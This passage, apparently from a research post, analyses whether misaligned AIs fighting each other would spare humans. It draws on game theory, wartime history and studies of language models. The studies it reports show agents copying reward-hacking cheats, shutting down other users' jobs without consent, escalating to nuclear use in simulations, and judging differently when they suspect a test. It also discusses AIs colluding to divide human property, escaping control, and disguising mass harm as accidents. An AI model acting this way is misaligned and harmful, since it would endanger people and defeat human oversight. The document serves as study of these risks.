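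| Merging into a shared successor whose goals are a weighted mix of theirs | They could hand over their resources and stop competing | Each could sabotage the design in its own favour | Only if people could specify their own values exactly |
| Simulating a partner | An AI could test the partner's honesty in a thousand situations | The simulation might be inaccurate | Perhaps, with a model trained on data about a person |

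Assadi doubts that any of this would remove the need for property rights, and he sees no obvious use for literally averaging two minds. He finds treaty bots the most intriguing idea, but notes that a less sophisticated party might not be able to inspect one properly. The supplement replies that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read, and that this would be worth the trouble if it made deals reliable.

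Researchers have begun work on simpler versions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes the CoopEval benchmark, which compares four ways to make cooperation stable among language-model agents. These methods change things such as whom an agent deals with, what it can find out and which agreements it can make, but not its goals. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. Governments could write such a treaty to protect civilians, but a misaligned AI might keep only the treaties it had made with other AIs.

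### Would better coordination leave people out?

A rule that protects everybody is attractive to AIs that can't verify much about one another. If AI B can't tell what AI A intends, it has to judge A by its conduct, and an AI that kills a helpless group may look like a dangerous partner. But if B can read A's mind, it can check directly whether A would rob an obsolete AI, and it learns nothing more from how A treats people.

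AIs that can negotiate in detail also have less need for a focal point. The enemies Schelling described settled on crude lines because they had no way to agree on finer ones. Two AIs could write a treaty that lists every protected system, guarantees the savings of retired systems, and leaves people out. People would then lose the protection that a cruder rule would have given them by accident.

An ageing AI can't inspect or make agreements with AIs that don't exist yet, though these are the greatest threat to it. An AI built to enforce a treaty might bind them, but only if it stayed stronger than every newcomer, and it could then overpower its makers too. A long record of sparing the weak might be one of the few ways to influence AIs that nobody has built yet, but they could interpret it as a custom that protects only other AIs.

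A treaty that excludes people also has to define who counts as a person. This is easy while humans have bodies and AIs run in data centres. It would be harder if some people existed as digital copies, others had computers in their brains, and many AIs owned companies jointly with human shareholders. The AIs might then find it easier to leave everyone's property alone than to work out which assets the treaty left unprotected. This is the strongest reason to think that Grace's mixed society would be safer, but nobody knows whether such a society would develop before AIs could do without people.

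Precedent would probably protect humans most during a middle period, when AIs already depend on trade with one another but can't yet verify each other's intentions. A war that began then would threaten that trade.

### An alliance against humans

If AIs can make reliable deals, they could agree to divide up what people own. *A Common-Sense Case* gives two versions of this worry. In the more exotic one, very capable AIs come to reason so similarly that each can predict the others as it would predict a copy of itself. Each knows that if it decides to join a conspiracy against humans and share the gains fairly, the others will decide the same, so they can conspire without communicating. Humans can't join because they don't reason this way and can't predict AIs that do.

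The simpler version requires only that AIs talk to each other faster than they talk to people. An analogy is a tribe that two rival colonial powers have just discovered. A member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in exchange for protection. The offer is good, and the powers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. But they meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe, and in those meetings each uses the tribe's offer to win concessions from its rival, until both prefer to divide the land between themselves.

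A commenter objected that misaligned AIs would be as hostile to each other as to people. On this view, AIs that were at least partly aligned would naturally form a coalition around their shared concern for humanity, and the others would have to band together in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. This is plausible if some partly aligned AIs are powerful enough to matter. In a war among AIs that share no human goals, none would have a reason to start such a coalition.

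The colonial story also depends on the rivals still talking. While two AIs are fighting in earnest, a human ally who controls a power grid may be worth more to one of them than any deal with the other. The AIs are more likely to ally against people before a war, when they are trying to avoid it, or at the end, when they are dividing what is left, so peace talks could be dangerous for bystanders.

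### Would every civilisation agree that stealing is bad?

Even if AIs don't need a broad rule, they might recognise one. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Andrew Critch (2026) imagines asking a vast range of intelligent beings whether something is good or bad, when all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the thing "Schelling-good" or "Schelling-bad", after Thomas Schelling, depending on which answer would be most common.

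Critch expects the answer on stealing to be "bad". A civilisation whose members can't count on keeping anything has to put a lot of resources into guarding what they have, and will struggle to carry out long plans. It is much easier to explain how a rule against stealing helps a civilisation grow than how a rule in favour of stealing would. Everyone can see this and can expect others to see it, so "bad" stands out as the answer to give. By similar reasoning, Critch thinks that permanently excluding humans or AIs as possible partners is Schelling-bad, and so is one civilisation destroying another.

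One commenter replied that the question doesn't distinguish stealing from one's own group from stealing from outsiders, though many societies do. A group that robs outsiders could say that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch answered that groups belong to larger groups, so theft between them does the same damage at a larger scale. But he suspected that if beings had to say which kind of theft was better, they might choose stealing from outsiders. AIs that regarded people as outsiders could therefore accept everything Critch says about theft among themselves and still approve of stealing from people.

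Another commenter, Wei Dai, noted that he constantly "kills" AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their computing resources. A civilisation of countless agents serving one superintelligence might do the same and never develop a moral idea of theft. Someone else defended Critch, arguing that coding agents currently have no resource rights, so taking their resources doesn't upset anyone's expectations. But AIs that had never recognised human property could use the same argument to justify taking it.

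A third critic proposed that it would be Schelling-good to exploit beings that have no power at all. Critch doubted this, since most beings would like a kind of cosmic insurance in case they became powerless themselves. This reply is the precedent argument on a much larger scale, and it has the same difficulty. An AI may want that protection for itself without being willing to spare the powerless, especially if nobody can withdraw the protection in response.

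Critch distinguishes recognising a rule from keeping it. He recalls communities where everybody knew the expected answer was "premarital sex is bad", but most people had it anyway. Two AIs could likewise agree that killing bystanders is bad and still kill them. For a norm of sparing bystanders to hold, each AI would also have to expect the other to comply and to respond to breaches, and Critch's argument gives no reason to expect either.

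### If the AIs are already at war

The precedent argument asks an AI to give up something now in order to be safer later. War makes this less attractive because the AI may not live to benefit. Suppose an AI expects to be obsolete in 50 rounds, and will by then own property worth 1,000 times what it would gain today by killing people. Let r be how much the killing raises the chance that other AIs will one day take that property. Sparing people is worthwhile if

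r × 1,000 × δ⁵⁰ ≥ 1.

If the AI is perfectly patient, δ depends only on the chance that it will survive each round.

| Chance of destruction in each round | δ | Present value of its future property | Smallest r that protects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 364 | 0.27% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 5.2 | 19% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.3 | None is high enough |

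In peacetime, even a slight fear of setting a precedent could be enough to deter an AI from killing people. If the AI faced a 10% chance of destruction in each round, killing people would have to raise its own risk by 19 percentage points to deter it. If the war also made killing people ten times as valuable to the AI, for example because their land would supply a decisive battle, the required increase at a 5% chance of destruction would go from 1.3 to 13 points, and at 10% no increase would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but an AI that might soon be destroyed has less reason to protect its long-term future.

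The other AIs may not regard wartime killing as a precedent for peacetime. Governments at war requisition land and goods from people whose property they otherwise respect, and the owners don't usually conclude that property rights have ended. An AI that seized farmland to win a battle could likewise call it an emergency measure. The more human deaths look like side effects of fighting, the less other AIs can infer from them about what will happen to their own savings.

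The Bolsheviks introduced War Communism during a civil war. It was an economic disaster, but they won the war and only then gave up the policy. An AI may likewise accept damage to trade during a war if it thinks it can repair that damage after winning.

People might also stop counting as bystanders. Assadi admits that his argument becomes much weaker if humans are killing AIs, and says he isn't at all optimistic about what would happen to people then. In a war, some humans would almost certainly attack data centres to defend themselves or to help one side. AIs could then treat killing humans as a response to an attack, which would set no precedent for killing AIs that keep the peace.

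The argument still partly holds if many AIs are still neutral. They would have to decide whom to supply, whom to join and whose promises to believe, and how each side treated people could be evidence of how it would treat a weak ally after the war. A side that needed their help would then have a reason to spare people now, since it would not have to wait 50 rounds for the benefit. But the neutral AIs would have to see people as a group like themselves, and be unable to learn how an AI would treat them simply by inspecting it.

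## How current AI models behave in simulated wars

Researchers have had language models fight simulated wars. The results give some idea of which limits today's models follow and for how long. Researchers have also tested how AI agents react when one of them breaks a rule.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

The most detailed test is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London. Payne had three models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

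Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score, which the models couldn't see. The scores run from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Returning all forces to their original positions scores 0, all-out conventional war 100, and a single tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

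| Level | Score | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row may overstate actual use, because the scale ranks a threat against cities above a strike on a battlefield. A model that made the threat without firing anything would still score above 450.

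In their written reasoning, all three models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a distinct line, much as Schelling would have expected, but they crossed it in most of their games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes signalling and threats.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose one, though a model that was losing might fight less fiercely. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

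The rules explain some of this. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against either side. A player that cared only about winning therefore had good reason to escalate.

The models were less willing to cross a higher threshold, an all-out attack on cities. None did so in games without a deadline, although Claude often threatened to. In its reasoning, Claude described the threat as a way to show resolve without using strategic weapons. But a limit that a model sets for itself is a norm only if it depends on what the rival does. These were also enemy cities, which were useful as hostages as long as they remained standing.

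The clearest case of mutual restraint came when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself without a deadline. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing ground. But playing a copy doesn't guarantee restraint. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's caution also didn't help it against other models, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against them.

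### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, whoever held more territory after a set number of turns, between 12 and 20, would win. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it was 900, halfway between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning, and GPT-5.2 won 75% of those games. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game.

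In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it launched a tactical strike and won. A threat of later retaliation has little force on the last turn, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, they read about the nuclear taboo and then that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

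The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the change was accidental.

Models' actions reached all-out war (level 1,000) three times in the tournament, but only once by choice. Gemini chose it on turn 4 of the scenario that rewarded striking first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one case, it had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had ordered several tactical strikes, three steps below, while "explicitly avoiding population centers", but the program turned that order into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

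GPT-5.2's care in choosing targets would not have saved anyone in those cities, and its rival could not tell that the attack was a mistake. The models could have admitted their accidents in public statements, but some planned to exploit them instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its rival might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. If warring AIs did the same, even a real accident would be hard to forgive, because each side would suspect the other of exploiting it.

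### The same model, asked only once

GPT-5.2 was also included in a larger test in which models hardly ever chose to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios. In the half that concerned escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state on whether to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

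Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

These figures contradict Payne's less sharply than they seem to, because his are per game and these are per decision. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independent of the other turns, it would use one in 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of 16-turn games. That is still well below 64%, so something about the longer games probably made the models more willing to use one. In a long game, a model may be losing and facing a rival that has already escalated, and its next choice may be only one step above its last. The scoring rules could also explain some of the difference.

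Alarming language had a smaller effect in the benchmark. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 4.2 percentage points more often. The largest increase for any model was 8.3 points.

The answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Tacit bargaining with such a model would be difficult because its past behavior would be a poor guide to its future behavior.

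### Which targets the models chose

Payne's scale measures how far a war escalates but gives little information about who dies. An earlier study, Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), looked at targets. It ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old models. In each, a single model controlled six fictional nations for 14 turns after one nation launched a surprise attack on its neighbour.

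The nations chose from 30 actions, including five types of strike on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from striking each civilian or dual-use target by averaging the tolls of three especially deadly real attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, a power facility as 10, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

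| Result | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

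Averaged over the three models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones as the models moved to deadlier targets. The chance that a turn included any strike on a civilian target rose from 2.5% to 25.3%. Drinkall warns that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes. The study had no human comparison group, so officers given the same list might have done better or worse.

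Llama struck civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini, but the three models hit dual-use targets at similar rates. A model that strikes fewer civilian targets can therefore still harm civilians by bombing dual-use ones, such as a power station that supplies a hospital.

*WARBENCH* (2026), a newer test of whether models follow the laws of war, found a similar weakness in stronger models. Every model broke the laws in some of the test's 136 scenarios. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without noting that hospitals are protected. The most advanced models caught flagrant violations but sometimes misjudged how much civilian harm was justified when they had to balance several military aims.

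The commercial models in *WARBENCH* refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet region, though the violence was just as severe. The developers' filters seem to respond to how sensitive a subject is, so a war between AIs over data centres might not trigger them.

### How a broken rule spreads

Norms last only if those who see a breach treat it as one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of cheating on programming tasks, offers some evidence on whether AI agents would do so. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricking the test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve.

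In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated once the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was labelled as accepted.

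Vaid also placed one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But every agent in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't copy the cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

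These results fit poorly with the precedent argument, according to which AIs that witness the destruction of a weak group will fear for themselves. Many of Vaid's agents took an unpunished breach as permission to do the same. But the cheating threatened none of them, and they also learned from it how to pass a test they would have failed by working honestly. An AI that sees a rival kill people would already know how to do it and would have more to fear from what the rival might do next.

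Agents that serve different users also have trouble sharing resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't, while a single agent achieved 64%.

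Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank another agent's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so the agents may have had sensible reasons for it. Even so, users have little protection if an agent will cancel their jobs without asking when it thinks it has a better use for the computers.

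Two studies are relevant to how agents might make and enforce rules. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines how agents in games modelled on international politics use messages to announce their intentions and to build informal rules. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tests agents that compete on shared computer systems and can interfere with each other's work. When an agent could complete its own task without interfering, a program that blocked interference prevented most of the harm. But agents could still put a rival at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of their own work.

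### What the simulated wars leave out

In all the war simulations, the models play or advise human states, and this affects what they do. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models given otherwise identical scenarios chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. In a sample of answers the researchers reviewed, a quarter of those for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The models were partly reproducing what people have written about these governments. An AI fighting for itself would have no such descriptions to follow, though it might still draw on human ideas about war.

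The civilians in these simulated wars usually belong to one of the sides. A model that spares an enemy city may be keeping its people as hostages to bargain with, or following what it has learned about human wars. Neither reason would necessarily lead it to spare people who belong to no side.

A model also loses nothing real when its simulated country is destroyed. This could make it more reckless than an AI that risks its own destruction, or more willing to play fair, since it gains nothing real by winning. Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, a 2026 study, reports such a difference in their judgments about war. If the effect is strong, a model's good conduct in a simulated war is weak evidence of how it would act in a war it believed was real.

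Finally, developers trained these models to be helpful and to avoid harm. That training probably contributed to GPT-5.2's efforts to keep its strikes away from cities, although Payne notes that outsiders can't confirm this. A misaligned AI might lack such habits and might also plan much better than these models. So we can't infer from the simulations how likely warring AIs would be to spare people, though they do show that a model can both describe a line correctly and cross it in the same game.

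### An experiment with true bystanders

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which AIs at war can harm people who belong to neither side. Drinkall's simulation came close, because one of its six nations was a neutral mediator with little military power. But the results sort strikes by type of target, so they don't show how often the other nations attacked the neutral one.

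Another test by Paliskara and colleagues offers a peaceful analogy. Agents tried to book urgent patients into a full clinic, which meant moving a routine patient who had no agent. When Opus 5 agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, 57% to 75% of the failures, depending on how the information arrived, happened because the agents had offered a later day rather than move a routine patient. This was a kind of restraint towards people who couldn't object, though the agents may only have been reluctant to change the calendar. They largely stopped doing this when given firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day.

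A direct test could use the bystander game. Two AI agents would fight over territory that includes a town, and the game would have a fixed chance of ending after each round. The town would have no agent, no weapons and no way to reward anyone. In each round, each agent would choose whether to work around the town or disregard it. The experimenters would set the stake s by awarding points for the residents' survival and could then change one feature at a time.

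| Change between versions | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| The town belongs to one side, or to neither | Whether people are less safe as bystanders than as enemy civilians |
| The rival can see harm to the town, or can't | Whether agents hold back because they expect a response |
| The instructions call the residents people, or just "units" | Whether training has given the model an aversion to killing people |
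| Weaker AIs watch and can later choose a side, or nobody watches | Whether agents worry about the precedent they set |
| Each agent plays a government, or an AI with a goal unrelated to people | Whether the model is imitating human states |

This experiment could test the theory's prediction that a rule protecting bystanders can hold only if the stake, s, is at least k + (1 − δ)a. If the advantage a is 2 and sparing the town means giving up k = 0.2, s must be at least 0.4 when each round has a 10% chance of being the last, and at least 0.8 when that chance is 30%. Purely strategic agents should therefore disregard the town when s is 0 and might spare it once s reaches the threshold. If the models spare it just as often when s is 0, something other than strategy is protecting it, most likely their training.

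B's response to a breach would be the most informative part of the experiment. The experimenters could program A to disregard the town in the fifth round, then see whether B attacks A's data centres, starts disregarding the town as well, or carries on as before. By repeating this with a town that belongs to B, they could measure how much B's response depends on whose people died.

Such an experiment would need many more games than Payne's tournament. Suppose agents spare an enemy town in 70% of games and a bystander town in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 games of each kind. They should also test several models, including some trained to pursue a narrow goal with no concern for people, since those would be closer to the misaligned AIs in question.

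## When restraint collapses

In the bystander game, two warring AIs can keep a rule that protects people only if δ ≥ 1 − (s − k)/a. Here s is what human survival is worth to an AI, k is what an AI loses by working around people, and a is the advantage of being the first to disregard them. If s is 1, k is 0.2 and a is 2, δ must be at least 0.6. All four values can change during a war.

### Desperation and the chance of a quick win

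Alexander Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 to find out when governments attack civilians. He identified two main causes. One is a government's desperation to win and to save its own soldiers in a long war of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down. The other is the desire to annex land, because the people living on it may threaten the invading army now and rebel later.

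Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) reached similar conclusions in *Covenants Without the Sword*, a study of interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They estimated how many civilians each side deliberately killed, whereas Downes had recorded only whether a state victimised civilians. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas, long wars and wars with expansive aims. The results were much the same without the two world wars.

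Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that states deliberately killed fewer civilians if they had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions, even when both sides had joined. Morrow's results are more favourable to treaties, but they cover many subjects besides the treatment of civilians. A treaty may help to protect prisoners or prevent the use of gas and still do little for civilians.

Democracy does not reliably protect civilians either. Downes (2007) finds in *Restraint or Propellant?* that democracies fighting wars of attrition kill about as many civilians as autocracies do, and perhaps more. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a democratic state of their own, because democracies rarely fight each other. That might prevent some wars, but Downes's finding suggests it would do little to protect civilians once a war of attrition had begun.

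In the bystander game, desperation raises a, the advantage of disregarding people. If disregarding them could save an AI from defeat, a might rise from 2 to 6, which would raise the required δ from 0.6 to about 0.87. Even a perfectly patient AI would then break the rule if each round had more than a 13% chance of being the last. An AI close to defeat also expects fewer future rounds, so its δ falls just as the required δ rises. An opportunity to win quickly has much the same effect on the stronger side, as when Germany returned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917.

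Restraint is easier for a country that is winning a war comfortably. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command centre, and killed 200 to 300 civilians sheltering there. Downes reports in *Targeting Civilians in War* that American officials immediately put Baghdad off limits and that aircraft struck few targets in the city afterwards. The officials could do this because they didn't need to bomb the capital to win.

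The historical evidence applies only partly to AIs, because much of the killing was meant to put pressure on an enemy government. The military historian Hew Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, criticises Downes for reducing a complex subject to a single set of explanations and for underrating the kind of government a country has. Britain blockaded Germany in the First World War partly in the hope that hungry Germans would overthrow the Kaiser. Bystanders can't overthrow an AI, and killing them puts no pressure on an AI that doesn't care about them. Desperation would therefore give AIs less reason to kill bystanders on purpose, but strong reason to take their land, electricity and water.

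Downes's second cause, the desire for territory, applies more directly to AI systems. People living around a captured data centre could cut its cables or help its former owner. An AI that wanted to keep the site might find it easier to remove them than to guard against them.

Spreading computers and backups over many places can reduce the advantage of a first strike, because no single attack can then decide the war. But if neither side can win quickly, the war may turn into the kind of long struggle that both Downes and Valentino and colleagues found most dangerous for civilians. The winning side could also offer terms that the loser can survive, but the loser would have to trust a rival that will be even stronger once the fighting stops.

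### When people are in the way

A race between two AIs raises a, because an AI that refuses to wait gets ahead of one that waits. It does not necessarily raise k, since neither AI loses ground to the other if both wait a month while people leave a valley. The size of the lead depends on how fast the AIs' industry is growing. An AI that waits a month while its rival doesn't ends up about 6% smaller than the rival if output doubles every year, and half the size if output doubles every month.

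The cost of sparing, k, rises when both AIs give up more by showing restraint. For example, people may occupy the only sites with enough water and power, or a third AI that never accepted the rule may be catching up with both of the others. If k rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while a stays at 2, the required δ rises to 0.95. If k exceeds s, which is 1 here, no δ is high enough.

The food shortage in Germany during the First World War shows how a war can make it harder to keep people alive. Downes attributes the fall in German food production to the British blockade. Strachan objects that the Germans contributed to it by moving farm workers into the war effort, mismanaging the distribution of food and misunderstanding the market. Germany let its food supply shrink, though not always deliberately, even though it depended on the people who went hungry.

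An army can also cause mass deaths by neglecting people it has displaced. In the Boer War, Britain put Boer families in camps to stop them from helping guerrillas, and many women and children died there. Downes quotes the historian Thomas Pakenham, who thought the British commander, Lord Kitchener, did not want them to die: "He was simply not interested." An AI could similarly move a city's population to keep to a schedule, without considering whether the people would survive.

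The best way to lower k is to make people easier to work around. AIs could build in deserts or at sea, and people could keep enough of their own food, water and power to live without the systems the AIs were fighting over. Most of this would take years and would have to be done before a war began. If all the AIs accepted a limit on how fast they could build, an AI that spared people would also fall less far behind. But each would have to check that the others weren't building in secret, and an AI that was already behind would have to accept staying there.

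### When the balance of power is about to change

Goldstein explains the danger of a power shift with a two-round bargaining game in which the winner of a first-round war also collects the benefits of the second round. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a war now but would have only a 20% chance next year. The two sides have a pot worth 1 to divide each year, and a war now destroys a tenth of it in both years. If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 each year, or 1.44 in total.

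If A waits, B can hold it to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 next year. Even if B gives A the entire pot this year, A ends up with only 1.18. B would have to promise to be generous next year too, and A has no reason to believe it. The same reasoning can turn a limited war into a total one, because the side that is falling behind does better by using everything it has while it still has the advantage.

Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, which some scholars think was meant to prevent Russia from growing stronger. He also cites research by the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that leaders treat the speed of a shift in power as a sign of how large it will be. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to arm, find allies or reach an understanding.

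AI systems could shift the balance of power faster than any country has. Goldstein warns of sudden jumps in ability, which make bargains hard to keep, and of a loop in which AIs improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next.

In the bystander game, the prospect of a jump lowers δ. Suppose a war has a 15% chance of ending in any round, so that a perfectly patient AI has a δ of 0.85, above the required 0.6. If each round also carries a 30% chance that one side makes a decisive breakthrough, the chance of another round falls to 0.85 × 0.7, or 0.595, and the rule fails because δ is now below 0.6.

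Restraint is even less likely to last if everyone knows when the war will end, as GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games with deadlines suggests. In the last round, only an AI with a stake of at least k + a would still have reason to spare people.

Goldstein proposes capping how fast AIs can improve and limiting their ability to improve other AIs. In the example above, a deal would be possible if a cap kept A's chance of winning next year at 60%. A could then expect at least 0.54 in the second year, and a large enough share of the first year's pot would bring its total above the 1.44 it expects from war. If A's chance of winning next year fell below about 49%, no share of the first year's pot would be large enough.

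But Goldstein also sees why AIs would resist a cap. A compromise that allows some self-improvement also allows some shift in power, so there is no obvious place to set the limit. Human governments might impose a cap on AIs they still control, but not on misaligned AIs that had already escaped. Warring AIs could agree on a cap only if they could detect secret training. The leading AI would also want a cap that preserved its lead, which would give the others a good reason to refuse.

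### When a breach is hard to see or trace

The condition δ ≥ 1 − (s − k)/a assumes that the rival notices every breach. Let v be the chance that it does, and suppose that enough people survive one breach for the AI's stake in them to return in the next round. With the original numbers, an AI that breaks the rule gets 5.2 in that round instead of 4, a gain of 1.2. If the rival notices, the rule ends and the AI loses 0.8 in every later round. Sparing people is at least as good when

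v × 0.8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.2.

| Chance that the rival notices a breach (v) | Lowest δ at which sparing holds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 0% | None |

An engineered epidemic or a poisoned aquifer might be near the bottom of this table, while the open bombing of a city would be at the top. The rule would therefore protect people better against open attacks than against secret ones. An AI that wanted humans gone would have reason to choose methods that look like accidents.

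More sensitive detection only partly solves the problem, because it also produces false alarms. Suppose each AI notices every real breach, but in each round there is a chance e that a false alarm ends the rule. The rule then holds only if δ × (1 − e) is at least 0.6. A 10% chance of a false alarm raises the required δ to 0.67, and a 30% chance raises it to 0.86. If the chance is above 40%, the rule fails however patient the AIs are.

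The AIs could jointly monitor disease, food and water, using sensors that both sides could check. But each would have a motive to tamper with the sensors, and data showing where people were dying could also reveal where a rival was operating. Monitoring would help most with large, slow harms such as famine, because the evidence would remain after the first report.

Machine speed makes false alarms more dangerous. Goldstein notes that AIs may decide far faster than people and that faster decisions tend to contain more errors. Suppose two AIs each answer every strike with one that does 20% more damage. After 38 replies, a strike does about a thousand times as much damage as the first. At one reply a second, this takes 38 seconds, whereas at one reply a day it takes more than five weeks, during which someone might discover that the first strike was an accident.

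Speed can also help to preserve a limit. If an AI can respond within a minute of a breach, its rival has only that minute to profit from it, so it has less reason to commit one. This works well for attacks on machines but poorly for attacks on people, because deaths can't be undone. The obvious remedy for hasty retaliation is a waiting period before any reply. But an AI will wait only if it is sure it can still retaliate afterwards, and a successful first strike might destroy its means of doing so.

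### When people and targets are hard to separate

To count attacks on civilians, Downes first has to define who is a civilian. According to the philosopher Michael Walzer, people lose their protection by taking part in military activity, such as fighting or working in a munitions factory. Others would remove protection only from those who pose an immediate threat to the enemy. Under either principle, Downes treats munitions workers as combatants, but not workers in the rest of the economy. He cites an estimate that 75% of people in an industrial country, and 66% in an industrial city, do not work in war-related industries.

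In a war between AIs, the engineers who keep a data centre running would be much like munitions workers. The status of people who maintain the power grid, or who drive the trucks that supply the engineers, is less clear. An AI looking for an advantage would have good reason to count them as military targets too. It would then claim that an attack on them was a military strike, while its rival would see it as a massacre.

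People who feed or shelter one side are at risk even if they never fight. Strachan writes that when the British invaded Zululand in 1879, they destroyed its farming and sacked its capital because the population sustained the Zulu warriors. If humans supplied one AI with labour or information, the other could attack whole regions for the same reason.

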